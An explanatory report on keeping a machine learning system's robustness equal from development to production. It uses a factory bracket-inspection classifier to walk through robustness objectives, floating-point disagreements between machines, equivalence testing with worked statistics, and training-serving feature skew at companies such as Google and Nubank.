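# Keeping a machine learning system equally robust from development to production

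## The four environments and what a robustness objective is

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure has fitted to examples. People seldom use a model on the machine where engineers trained it. It moves through a series of environments, each made up of the hardware, software, configuration, data and surrounding services in which the system runs at that stage. There are commonly four: development, where engineers build the model; integration, where they join it to other components; pre-production, where they rehearse the release; and production, where real users depend on it.

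Robustness is, roughly, a system's ability to keep working when conditions get worse, such as when the image is dark, the sensor is noisy, or an attacker has tampered with the input. Engineers measure it mostly in the earlier environments, where failures do little harm, but users need it in production. The measurement holds in production only if the system behaves there as it did in testing, and there are many reasons it might not.

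### An inspection system on its way to the factory floor

Suppose a factory that makes metal brackets wants an image classifier to tell sound brackets from defective ones in photographs. In development, an engineer trains the classifier on a workstation with a powerful graphics processor (GPU), using a few thousand stored photographs that colleagues labelled by hand. Nobody is waiting for the answers, and errors are only recorded in a spreadsheet.

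In integration, engineers connect the classifier to the camera driver, the conveyor controller, the database and the operator's screen, or to stand-ins such as a script that replays stored files in place of a camera. Faults appear here that are unrelated to how well the model recognises defects. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection cell at the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey. Its two robots published messages under the same standard names, so neither worked reliably on a shared network until the engineers gave each robot its own namespace.

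For pre-production, the team installs the release on the kind of computer that will stand beside the line, with the production library versions, and feeds it images at the speed of the conveyor. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Muthu, 2026) lists common problems on such machines: the camera's software alters the image, heat slows the processor, or a driver mismatch silently disables the accelerator chip. Muthu leads a software team at the industrial-computer maker Advantech and offers no new measurements, so the list is supported only by a practitioner's experience.

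The next environment adds real parts, dirt and factory lighting. At Silverline, overhead lamps threw glare and shadows onto glass and metal, and the defect detector got worse. The team added and moved lamps, fitted a polarising lens and retrained on images from the new lighting. The detector then reached about 85% accuracy. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms on white cooker hoods, where it mistook backlit button icons for flaws. Ünal and colleagues judged this acceptable for a pilot because an operator looks at every region the detector flags. This safeguard is part of the cell, so it is absent when an engineer tests the model alone. Checking flagged regions also lets the operator dismiss false alarms but not catch defects that the detector missed.

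Organisations differ in how strictly they separate environments. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) publishes the rules for its own software teams online. UKHSA's *Environments*, last updated in August 2025, lists eight environments, seven of which fit the fourfold division.

| Stage | UKHSA's environments | Size | Data allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Local development | Lightweight | Synthetic only |
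| Integration | Continuous integration, pull request, development, quality assurance | Lightweight | Synthetic only |
| Pre-production | Pre-production | Full-scale | Synthetic or anonymised |
| Production | Production | Full-scale | Live, including personal data |

The eighth, "training", is used to teach staff, not to train models. Other names can mislead too. UKHSA's "development" environment is a shared space where a team tests its components together after merging code, so this report places it under integration.

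Only production may hold live data. Pre-production must mirror production's configuration and include every integration, but teams should connect it to non-production copies of external services. A team that follows all these rules therefore still tests with different data and different copies of those services from the ones it will meet after release. UKHSA wrote the rules for software in general, where this may matter little, but it matters more for a classifier, whose behaviour depends on the fine detail of its inputs. The difference in data is easier to reduce for the bracket factory than for a health agency, because a photograph of a bracket identifies nobody and engineers can copy production images back to the earlier stages.

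### What a robustness objective contains

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) sets out a method for measuring robustness in ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on the statistical assessment of neural networks. ISO closed the vote on the draft in April 2026 but had not yet published a final version, so the text could still change. The draft defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. Nobody can test every circumstance, so most of the draft explains how to narrow this definition to something testable. The team describes the domain of use, which is the range of inputs the system is meant to handle, and specifies the kind and intensity of the perturbations, or disturbances, it should withstand. The team also chooses a metric and sets a threshold before the assessment begins. The resulting robustness objective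 is a stated limit on how far performance may fall under the specified disturbances.

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, reach nearly the same structure by analysing the concept. For them robustness is a relation between a target, which ought to hold steady, and a modifier, which somebody changes. In symbols, the target T is robust to the modifier M if

d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D.

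Here do(M) = m means somebody sets the modifier M to the value m, D is the range of values that count, d measures how far the target T moves, and α is the tolerance. A robustness claim must specify T, M, D and α to be testable. For the brackets, T could be the share of defective parts the classifier catches, M the brightness of the lamps, D the range from 80% to 120% of normal brightness, and α two percentage points.

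Results from factory inspection show how much each choice matters, and why a score means little unless its domain is stated. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) retested a detector that learns from images of defect-free products and flags departures from them. On the benchmark where its designers reported results, it scored 99.7 at separating defective from defect-free images, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. On MVTec AD 2, a newer and harder benchmark, the same method scored 63.4 even after retraining.

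"Changed lighting" turns out to be too vague a name for a perturbation. In the same tests underexposed images lowered the detector's score by 4.0 points, while overexposed ones raised it by 1.1. (Each condition had at most twelve sound images per product and the model came from one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.)

Changing the metric can even reverse a robustness ranking. Liang and Osorio Rivera compared two versions of the detector, one that summarises the normal look of each image in six patterns and one that uses a single pattern. Under one of the lighting shifts, the six-pattern version lost 1.7 points at telling defective images from sound ones, while the single-pattern version lost 5.1. At marking where the defect lay, the six-pattern version lost more, 9.3 points against 4.3. *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned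 Selection* (2026) describes a related problem in circuit-board inspection, where a model chosen for how precisely it locates defects may raise too many false alarms on good boards once the boards' appearance changes.

ISO requires a team to derive the threshold from the task, the context of use and existing knowledge. A team with no threshold at the outset must set one during design, from a baseline measurement. The draft gives no standard figures, which is reasonable given the range of systems it covers, but it therefore relies heavily on the honesty of whoever sets the threshold. The main protection is setting the threshold before seeing the results, because a team that has already seen them can always find a threshold that its system passes.

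ISO distinguishes several things that a team might want to hold steady, and three of them matter most here. Stability means that the output does not change at all under the perturbation. Limited sensitivity means that the output may move, but only within a set distance. A performance drop is the difference between the system's score in expected conditions and its score in disturbed ones. For the bracket classifier, with lamps anywhere between 80% and 120% of normal brightness, objectives of each kind might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

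- Stability: the verdict changes for at most 5 brackets in 1,000.
- Limited sensitivity: the defect score, which runs from 0 to 1, moves by at most 0.05 for at least 99% of brackets.
- Performance drop: the share of defective brackets that the classifier catches falls by at most 2 percentage points.

A system can meet one of these objectives and fail another. Suppose 100 brackets in a batch of 1,000 are defective and the classifier catches 90 of them in normal light. In dim light it misses 8 of those 90 but catches 8 of the 10 it had missed before. It still catches 90, so the performance drop is zero, but at least 16 verdicts have changed and the stability objective fails. Similarly, if the cut-off for "defective" is 0.50, a score that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the verdict even though the change in score is well within the sensitivity limit.

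Performance drop can also mislead a team that uses it across environments. Suppose the classifier catches 97% of defective brackets in normal light and 95% in dim light during development, but 88% and 87% in production. The drop has shrunk from two percentage points to one, so production looks more robust than development, although the factory now ships far more defective brackets. The objective needs a fixed baseline or a minimum catch rate for every environment.

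### Why two computers can disagree about the same sum

Two computers may return different scores for the same photograph, even with the same parameters, because they approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers. These keep a fixed number of significant binary digits and round away the rest. Single precision keeps 24 digits and double precision keeps 53.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a small example, 2^24 + 1 - 2^24, which equals 1. In single precision, a computer can store 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. It therefore rounds the intermediate result, 16,777,217, to 16,777,216, and subtracting 2^24 leaves 0. Double precision can store 16,777,217 exactly, so the same calculation gives 1.

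Extra digits only move the problem to larger numbers. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 gives 0 if the computer rounds down, for the same reason as before. Reordering it as 2^53 - 2^53 + 1 gives 1 on the same machine at the same precision.

A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums. To finish them quickly, processors split each sum into parts, compute the parts in parallel and add the results. How they split it depends on the chip and the software library. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit step by step, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment. It is bitwise reproducible if it returns the same result, to the last digit, on different hardware. Many machine learning libraries have a setting that makes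 computations deterministic, but it does not make them bitwise reproducible.

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) measured how common the disagreement is. They ran trained image classifiers on fixed inputs across 75 hardware configurations, and a single model and input produced up to 26 different outputs. Repeated runs on the same machine gave identical outputs on CPUs, but 39 of 99 outputs varied on GPUs. The library they used, a 2021 version of TensorFlow, times several algorithms for the same operation just before the first run and keeps the fastest. Which algorithm is fastest can depend on the machine's load at that moment, so load can alter the arithmetic as well as the speed.

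Most of these differences are tiny. For one picture of a garment, Schlögl and colleagues report that two Intel processors gave the label "shirt" with confidence 0.98742348 and an AMD processor gave "shirt" with 0.98742346. On a borderline picture, the Intel machines gave "shirt" at 0.50000011 and the AMD machine gave "coat" at 0.49999996. Such flips were too rare to show up in test-set accuracy, though an attacker can craft images that sit on the boundary. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) notes that converting a result to lower precision can erase some differences, while others survive into later stages of the computation. On this evidence, moving the bracket classifier to another processor at the same precision would by itself change very few verdicts, and only where the score was already almost exactly at the cut-off.

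### A changed environment and a changed world

Szász and colleagues write f(x; θ) for the network as a mathematical function, with input x and parameters θ, and r(x; θ, E) for what a computer returns when it runs the network in environment E. E covers the number format, the hardware, the software's optimisations and the order of operations. This notation helps to distinguish changes in the environment from changes in the world. A change of environment alters E, so the computer processes the same photograph differently. If a lamp ages or a supplier switches to a shinier alloy, the photographs change while E stays the same.

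The MVTec AD 2 benchmark, from the software company MVTec, includes an example of the second kind. MVTec photographed the same scenes for the benchmark's two hidden test sets, using regular lighting for the first and varied lighting for the second. The detector that Liang and Osorio Rivera tested scored 34.5 out of 100 at locating defects in the first set and 28.5 in the second. Since the scenes and the trained model were the same, the change in lighting caused the six-point drop.

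In a running factory the cause is harder to see, and the remedy depends on it. An engineer can keep a fixed set of photographs and run it through both environments. If the same photograph gets different scores, something in the environment has changed, and the engineer looks for a new library version or a missing accelerator (how large a difference deserves attention is a statistical question). If the old photographs still get their old scores but the model misses defective brackets on the line, the inputs have changed, and the team needs fresh labelled images, a retrained model or better lamps. The Silverline engineers did some of each. Replaying the fixed set also helps when pre-production uses synthetic images and production uses live ones, because a gap between those two results could come from the images or from the machines.

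A new camera can count as a change in the world or in the environment. Each model of digital camera sharpens, corrects colour and compresses images differently. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon et al., 2020) found that this processing was a significant source of disagreement between devices shown nearly identical scenes. By Muthu's account of the experiments, 14% to 17% of images got a different label on at least one device. A new camera is a change in the world if the input is the file that reaches the classifier, but a change in the environment if the input is the bracket under the lamp. The second reading suits a factory better, since its engineers choose the camera and control its settings but don't control the alloy. However, it makes the replay more laborious, because replaying stored files skips the new camera's processing. Somebody has to photograph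 the same brackets with both cameras.

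## What equivalence requires and how it is tested

A claim that a system is equally robust in development and production can mean at least four things. For a fixed set of inputs and perturbations, they run roughly from the most demanding to the least:

- Bitwise identity: both environments return exactly the same numbers.
- Decision agreement: the numbers may differ, but every input gets the same verdict.
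- Score equivalence: some verdicts may differ, but the two failure rates lie within an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that the team decided before testing would not matter.
- Common compliance: each environment meets the stated objective, such as failing on at most 5% of perturbed inputs.

Bitwise identity guarantees decision agreement, and decision agreement guarantees equal failure rates on the inputs tested. Score equivalence and common compliance do not imply each other. Suppose the failure rate limit is 5% and the equivalence margin is 1 percentage point. A classifier that fails on 4.8% of dimmed photographs in development and 5.4% in production is equivalent but exceeds the limit in production. One that fails on 1.0% in development and 4.5% in production meets the limit in both but is not equivalent, and its engineers should want to know why it fails more than four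 times as often after release.

Few teams that run large language models can require decision agreement. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model on 25,282 benchmark questions, then repeated the run, switched the serving software, used one GPU instead of eight, and moved to a different type of GPU. In theory, none of these changes should affect the answers. Each one flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers from right to wrong or back, with 1.3% flipping when the run was simply repeated. Overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points.

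Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairs of published results. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 others from wrong to right. This might not matter to the bracket factory, or the newly missed brackets might all have the one kind of crack that causes accidents. Singh therefore recommends reporting the share of answers that changed alongside the difference in scores.

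### Two one-sided tests

The usual significance test looks for evidence against the hypothesis that two failure rates are equal. A non-significant result can mean that the rates are equal or that the sample was too small to reveal the difference. Researchers often assume that the rates are equal. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

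An equivalence test starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the difference is big enough to matter, and concludes equivalence only if the data rule that out. The method comes from pharmacology, where companies had to show that a cheaper drug works as well as the original. Write D for the true failure rate in production minus the true rate in development, and m for the margin. The hypotheses are

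H0: D ≤ -m or D ≥ m

H1: -m < D < m.

Because H0 has two halves, the analyst runs two one-sided tests, usually at the 5% level, and must reject both halves. Let d be the observed difference and SE its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves d from D. In a large sample the analyst rejects the lower half if (d + m)/SE is above 1.645, and the upper half if (d - m)/SE is below -1.645. Rearranging the two conditions gives

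d - 1.645 × SE > -m and d + 1.645 × SE < m.

The left-hand sides are the two ends of the 90% confidence interval for D. This is the proof that Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give for the rule most people use, which is to conclude equivalence exactly when the whole 90% interval lies between -m and m. (Small samples need a number somewhat larger than 1.645.)

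The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because both have to succeed. A correction is normally needed when success in either test would be enough, since each then adds its own chance of a false positive. If production is truly worse by m or more, equivalence can be declared wrongly only if the upper test gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency asks for 95% intervals, which reduce this risk to 2.5%.

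An interval that crosses the margin is inconclusive and should be reported that way. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which tests whether robot controllers can compute an action in one step instead of several, declares two methods different only if the whole interval lies outside the margin. This avoids flagging differences that are real but too small to matter.

### A worked example

Suppose the bracket factory photographs defective brackets in dim light and counts a failure whenever the classifier labels one as sound. The failure rate is 4.0% in development and 4.6% in production, and the equivalence margin is 1 percentage point.

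With 2,000 separate photographs in each environment, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.04 × 0.96/2,000 + 0.046 × 0.954/2,000) = 0.0064, or 0.64 points.

The 90% interval is therefore 0.6 ± 1.06, or about -0.5 to 1.7 points. It includes zero, so there is no significant difference, but it also extends well past 1 point, so the team has not shown equivalence. If the team had stopped at the ordinary test, it might have announced that production was as robust as development, even though these data are compatible with a failure rate 1.7 points higher.

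With 20,000 photographs in each environment and the same failure rates as before, the interval narrows to about 0.3 to 0.9. The difference between the environments is now statistically significant, but they are also equivalent. Production is slightly worse, but by less than the factory said mattered.

Alternatively, the team can run the same 2,000 photographs through both environments. Say 76 fail in both, 16 only in production and 4 only in development, which gives the same rates as before. The difference depends only on the 20 photographs with changed verdicts. Writing b for the 16, c for the 4 and n for the 2,000, the standard error is

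√(b + c - (b - c)²/n)/n = 0.0022, or 0.22 points,

and the interval is about 0.2 to 1.0 (0.97 before rounding), which just passes. Pairing helps because a photograph that is hard in one environment is usually hard in the other, so the luck of which photographs the team happened to collect mostly cancels out.

| Design | 90% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
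|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 separate inputs in each | -0.5 to 1.7 | No | Not shown |
| 20,000 separate inputs in each | 0.3 to 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| The same 2,000 inputs in both | 0.2 to 1.0 | Yes | Just |

That last verdict depends on the choice of formula. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) tested ten ways of computing a paired interval on samples of 10 to 100 pairs. Nominal 90% intervals from the simple formula above contained the true value only 81% of the time on average. The formula should do better with 2,000 pairs, but 20 changed verdicts are still few. Two of the better formulas in Newcombe's comparison put the upper limit for the brackets at 1.00 and 1.01 points, both slightly over the margin. Tango's method, set out in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, gives 1.02. With any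 of these three, equivalence just fails. The European Medicines Agency requires companies to name their formula in advance, which prevents them from choosing one after the fact to get the verdict they want.

The paired test was also too small for a difference of this size. If the true difference is 0.6 points and the same share of verdicts changes, a repeat with 2,000 fresh photographs would pass only about 56% of the time, even with the simple formula. For an 80% chance of passing, the factory would need about 3,850 photographs, or about 32,000 in each environment if it cannot pair them.

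The team may also set an absolute limit of 5% failures. It has shown compliance in either setting if the upper end of the 90% interval for that setting's failure rate is below 5%. With 2,000 photographs, the upper end is about 4.8% for development and 5.4% for production, so the team has shown compliance only for development. Pairing doesn't help here because it makes the estimate of the difference more precise, but not the estimate of either rate. With 20,000 photographs, the upper end for production falls to about 4.85%, which is low enough to show compliance.

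### Keeping the comparison fair

These calculations assume that the inputs are independent. If the 2,000 photographs show 100 brackets from 20 angles each, one bracket that is hard to judge may account for 20 failures, and the intervals above are too narrow. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a method for comparing two models tested on the same clustered data. Its test is one-sided and establishes only that the new model is not worse than the reference by more than the margin. Many teams will want only that, and in the bracket example it gives the same verdicts, because only the upper limit was in doubt. The lower test is still useful because a surprisingly good production result under dim light may mean that the lights were never dimmed.

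Pairing also requires the same inputs and the same scoring. Singh found published comparisons in which the original model and the compressed one answered different sets of questions. In a small side experiment, Singh changed only the software that picks the final answer out of a model's text, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If development and production use different scoring code, a difference in scores may come from the code rather than the model.

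Only changed verdicts affect the difference, so a test can be shortened by dropping inputs whose verdicts stay the same across repeated runs. Kübler and colleagues ran a 12,032-question test ten times with some randomness added and found 5,604 questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Without those questions, they still caught 86% to 89% of the changes in two altered versions of the model. That is a good trade-off for detecting damage, but an equivalence test needs more caution because the missing changes can make two environments look more alike than they are.

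The European Medicines Agency warns about this bias in equivalence trials. Sloppy work tends to hide the effect in a trial meant to show that one drug is better than another, which counts against the company, but in an equivalence trial it helps the company by making the treatments look similar. Likewise, if the script that darkens the photographs silently fails in both environments, the two failure rates will agree closely even though neither measures performance on darkened photographs. In medicine, the most direct check is to add a third group of patients on a placebo, which is often hard to justify ethically. An engineer can damage a copy of the classifier on purpose and confirm that the test rejects it.

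### Choosing the margin

A margin should be based on the consequences of a difference. Suppose the factory makes 50,000 brackets a month and 2% of them, or 1,000, are defective. A one-point rise in the failure rate on those means ten more defective brackets shipped every month. Statistical methods can't settle whether that is tolerable, because it depends on what the brackets hold up.

Lakens and the European Medicines Agency disagree about what to do when a suitable margin would need too large a sample. Lakens proposes that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin set it at the smallest effect they have the resources to study. The agency calls it bad practice to pick an arbitrary margin because it is achievable, and wants companies to admit that they can't show equivalence to the expected standard. Lakens's advice makes sense in a field where nobody can say how much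 a small effect matters, but engineers usually can, so the agency's rule fits robustness better.

Small margins are expensive. For a paired test with an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the number of inputs is roughly

n = 8.6 × p/m²,

where p is the share of inputs whose verdict changes. With p at 1% and a margin of 1 point, that comes to about 860 photographs, and halving the margin quadruples the number. The 8.6 follows from the sample-size formula in Lakens. Singh uses 6.2, which makes Singh's published counts about 28% too low, but Singh's observation about p still holds. Compressed models changed 14% of verdicts on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder science test. Certifying equivalence on MMLU therefore takes almost three times as many questions, even though it is the easier test.

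*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight top-scoring models. It sets the equivalence margin at 5 points because the gap between these models and the next tier is 30 to 48 points, then repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points. Reporting several margins is useful because readers can apply their own. The argument from the gap is weaker, and the European Medicines Agency rejects a similar one for drugs on the grounds that a large benefit does not make a large loss acceptable.

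Most developers of compressed models don't argue for any margin. Singh audited 16 public claims that a compressed model matches its original, and none stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a number taken from the evaluation itself.

### Several objectives at once

A real system has several objectives, such as those for dim light, blur and noise. If the team will declare the environments equivalent only when every objective passes, it again needs no correction, for the same reason as before. However, requiring every objective to pass raises the risk of failing by chance. If ten independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time, and an 80% chance overall requires about 98% on each. A team that tests ten objectives and advertises the ones that passed does need a correction, because each extra test raises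 the chance that at least one passes by luck.

Pooling the results into one score takes less work but can hide a fault that affects only some conditions. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of the Llama model with its parameters stored in 8 bits. A test on the pooled benchmarks found no unusual drop, since one at least as large would occur by chance 21% of the time. The figure was 1.4% for a test that looks for the worst drop on any single benchmark and corrects for having picked the worst. They recommend running both tests, along with a third that combines the separate results, and investigating if any of the three detects a drop. These tests look for damage and do not establish equivalence, but a team that wants one verdict for blur, noise and darkness together faces the same choice.

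### Rare failures

A margin of 1 percentage point makes sense when the failure rate is 4%, but when the rate is 0.1%, it would let failures rise almost elevenfold. For rare and serious failures, an absolute limit on the failure rate is usually a better objective, though it takes a lot of testing. If a system handles n independent inputs without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 2,000 inputs, that bound is 0.15%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inputs with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

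With 54 pairs and no disagreements, the simple paired formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the two environments are certain to have the same failure rate. One of the better methods in Newcombe gives a 95% interval of -6.6 to 6.6 percentage points.

The ISO/IEC draft standard suggests looking for rare failures deliberately. In one method, multi-level splitting, engineers keep the simulated inputs that came closest to failing, vary them, keep the closest again, and multiply the proportions that got through each stage. If one in ten gets through each of four stages, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the estimate takes far fewer runs than plain sampling. The draft notes that such methods explore widely but guarantee nothing, unlike formal proof, which covers every input in a defined range. The estimate also depends on how accurate the simulation is, and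 a rare fault in the production camera's driver won't appear in the simulation.

### Systems that vary from run to run

Some systems give different results each time on the same machine. Schlögl and colleagues saw this on GPUs, and language models that choose words at random do it by design. For such systems a single run in each environment can mislead however many inputs it includes. Knopov and Shvai write the variance of the observed difference between A and B, when every run has fresh inputs, as

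(σ_A² + v_A)/n_A + (σ_B² + v_B)/n_B,

where n is the number of runs, σ² the variance between runs and v the variance due to the choice of inputs. More inputs reduce v and leave σ² as it was. Suppose the classifier's failure rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. One run in each environment, even with unlimited photographs, gives an interval of about ±1.2 points, which cannot fit inside a margin of 1. An 80% chance of passing takes at least five runs in each, and somewhat more in practice because the team has to estimate the variation too.

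Knopov and Shvai ran into this problem when they compared two ways of training an image model. The methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but with two runs of each, the test could not confirm equivalence at a margin of 0.01. They later calculated that the test had about a 3% chance of success, and that they would have needed twelve runs of each method for an 80% chance, even if the two were identical. The randomness in their experiment came from retraining, so the figure of twelve is most relevant to a team that retrains its model in each environment. A team that copies one trained model everywhere will often see less variation, but it has to measure the variation to know. Repeated runs are also no substitute for more photographs, because even a hundred runs on the same 2,000 pictures would leave the team uncertain about how the model performs on others.

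(For systems that produce text, testers can also compare samples of the text directly instead of scoring each answer.)

### Small differences that add up

Small differences can add up when a team compares each environment only with the one before. With four environments and a margin of 1 percentage point per comparison, the failure rate can rise from 4.0% in development to 4.9%, 5.8% and finally 6.7% in production while every comparison stays within the margin.

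Medical researchers call this biocreep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four successive trials, each comparing a new treatment with the previous one, after which the accepted treatment could be 40% less effective than the original. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin on the original drug's trials against placebo. A machine learning team can similarly store the development model, inputs and results as a fixed reference and compare every later environment with it. Production is then within 1 point of development, and no two environments can be more than 2 points apart. The team could instead compare each environment with the previous one and divide the margin by three, but each comparison would then need about nine times as many inputs.

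Successive releases can creep in the same way, and there will be many more than three of them. An absolute limit helps in both cases because it doesn't shift with the baseline.

### Do the environments have to be identical?

Few organisations can afford four identical environments, and the law may prohibit some from having them. A developer's workstation won't match a production cluster, and privacy law can keep real patients' records out of test systems. Most teams could not achieve equal robustness if it required identical environments.

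Equivalence requires controlling only the differences between development and production that affect an objective. A different number format might change the verdict on whether an objective is met, but a slower disk in development won't unless the objective includes a time limit. The ISO/IEC draft takes this view. It treats changes to the arithmetic or software at deployment as expected, and recommends statistical methods to check that the system still meets the thresholds from validation.

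It is hard to know which differences matter. A team can list the ones it knows about, but the dangerous ones tend to be missing. A paired replay through the whole system avoids much of this problem because it measures the combined effect of every difference on the verdicts, including differences nobody thought of. It is also often lawful, because the team can run its own test photographs in production without copying production data out.

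A replay can't cover live data. Where the law requires that data to stay in production, the team can run the test there and take out only the totals. *Suitability Filter* (2025) sets up an equivalence test that compares a classifier's performance on its original data with its performance on the data it receives in use. The inputs differ, so they can't be paired, and the bracket test would need about 32,000 photographs in each environment instead of 3,850 in all. Somebody also has to establish the right answer for each live input. The factory can pull brackets off the line and inspect them by hand, but a health agency may have to wait months to learn whether a prediction was correct.

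## Google's feature pipelines: different code for training and serving

The bracket classifier works directly on photographs. Many commercial models instead use features, which are properties of each case, such as how many purchases a customer made in the past week. Somebody has to write a program to calculate each feature, and often there are two, one for training and one for serving.

Suppose a payment company wants a model to flag fraudulent card payments, and one feature is the customer's number of purchases in the past week. For training, a data scientist writes a query that computes this count for every payment in months of stored transactions. The query can run for hours. In production the company has a fraction of a second to decide, so an engineer writes a separate service that looks up one customer's recent purchases or fetches a count that another job prepared overnight. If the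 two programs return different counts for the same customer at the same moment, the model receives inputs in production that neither its training nor its robustness tests covered.

Engineers at Google did much to establish the name for this problem, training-serving skew. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, Zinkevich defines it broadly as a difference between a model's performance in training and in use. The difference can arise because the two pipelines handle data differently, because the data change between training and use, or because the model's own output affects the data it later learns from. The first cause matters most when comparing development with production, since changes in the data reflect changes in the world rather than differences between the two environments.

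### How the two calculations come apart

The simplest cause of skew is duplicated logic. Almeida, an engineer writing for the digital bank Nubank, blames most skew on miscommunication between the data scientists who train a model and the engineers who deploy it. In one of Almeida's examples, the training code counts purchases over 30 days and the serving code over 15. In another, a fraud feature should count only settled purchases, but the serving code counts all purchases.

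Dates cause similar trouble. Almeida describes a feature that counts transfers in the last day, which the data scientist meant as the last 24 hours and the engineer read as the time since midnight. At nine in the morning, the live count covers nine hours instead of 24. Time zones can also make the counts differ when both programs count by calendar day. If the training query uses Greenwich time and the live service uses São Paulo time, which is three hours behind, the query starts a new day at 9 p.m. in São Paulo. For the next three hours, it leaves out nearly everything the customer bought that day.

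Feature values in a live system can also be older than those used in training. The food-delivery company DoorDash trained an advertising model by pairing each past ad view with feature values from the day before. In *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models*, Song, Miao and Kumar (2024) found that most live values described what customers had done two to three days earlier, because processing and uploading took longer than the team had assumed. The live database also never deleted entries, so it kept returning a customer's old value after that value had become blank. For one feature, covering a customer's past three months with a particular restaurant, Song, Miao and Kumar estimated that 45.6% of the values fetched were leftovers of this kind, counting any value older than four days as a leftover.

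The two programs may follow different conventions for missing values. In another of Almeida's examples, the training software records the size of an empty list as blank, while the live service records it as 0. A model can handle a blank, meaning "unknown", very differently from a 0, meaning "none".

Finally, a training query runs long after the events, so it can pick up facts that nobody had at the time. A customer's count of disputed payments keeps rising for weeks as cardholders read their statements, and a careless query will attach the final count to a payment made before the first dispute. In the extreme case, the training data contain the answer the model is supposed to predict. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017), which describes Google's platform for building and running models, warns that a model trained on such data passes validation and then performs badly in production,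 where the answer isn't available. Almeida suspects this kind of leak when a feature has values in training but is blank for every live request.

### The Google Play measurement

Google's app store, Google Play, uses a model to rank apps for visitors to its homepage. When the team moved this model to TFX, the platform compared the training data with logs of the features served on the same day. A few features were always present in training and always missing from the logs, so the model had learned to use information it never received in production. The team removed the skew and tested the change in an online A/B experiment, which shows different versions to different groups of users. Baylor and colleagues report that installs from the store's main landing page rose by 2%.

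This is good evidence that skew can hurt a model's performance, because both versions ran on live users and a change in the season or in the apps on offer would have affected both. But it comes from one model at one company, and the figure measures average usefulness. Google did not report how robust the model was to disturbances before and after the repair.

Zinkevich describes another 2% rise in Google Play's install rate, which came solely from refreshing a table of feature data that had not been updated for six months. In such cases the system keeps running and the model still returns plausible scores. With regular retraining, the model adapts to the bad data, so quality declines too slowly for anyone to notice.

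TFX therefore checks data automatically against a schema, which lists the features that should be present, the share of examples that should contain them and the values they may take. By 2019 hundreds of Google's product teams used this system on several petabytes of data a day (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, 2019). TFX can also check each new model before release. Baylor and colleagues recall that no team asked for these checks and few switched them on until after a production failure that the checks would have caught.

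### Log, recompute, compare

The most direct test for skew is a version of the paired replay that uses features instead of photographs. Almeida describes this test for Nubank, and Chronon's *Online Offline Consistency* describes much the same procedure. Chronon is an open-source feature platform that Airbnb developed.

1. Log every feature value exactly as the live model received it, with the request's identifier and the time.
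2. Run the training code for the same requests, using only data that existed at each logged time.
3. Join the two sets of values by identifier and compare them row by row.
4. Compare the distribution of each feature in the two sets, and raise an alarm if the distance between them exceeds a threshold.

For the row-by-row comparison, Chronon reports the share of rows where the values differ, the share where only the live value is missing, and the share where only the recomputed value is missing. (The formula printed for this last share counts rows where both values are present, which must be a mistake.) Almeida also tracks the average and percentiles of the difference. A gap in only the top percentiles suggests a temporary fault that affected a few requests, while a gap in all of them usually means the logic is wrong. Differences from floating-point rounding seldom matter, so the comparison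 needs a small tolerance.

The join should keep requests that appear on only one side. Almeida gives the example of a credit model that a bank trained on customers' first loans and then mistakenly applied to later ones. Every feature might be correct, but the training code produces no rows for requests for later loans because the model was never meant to be used on them.

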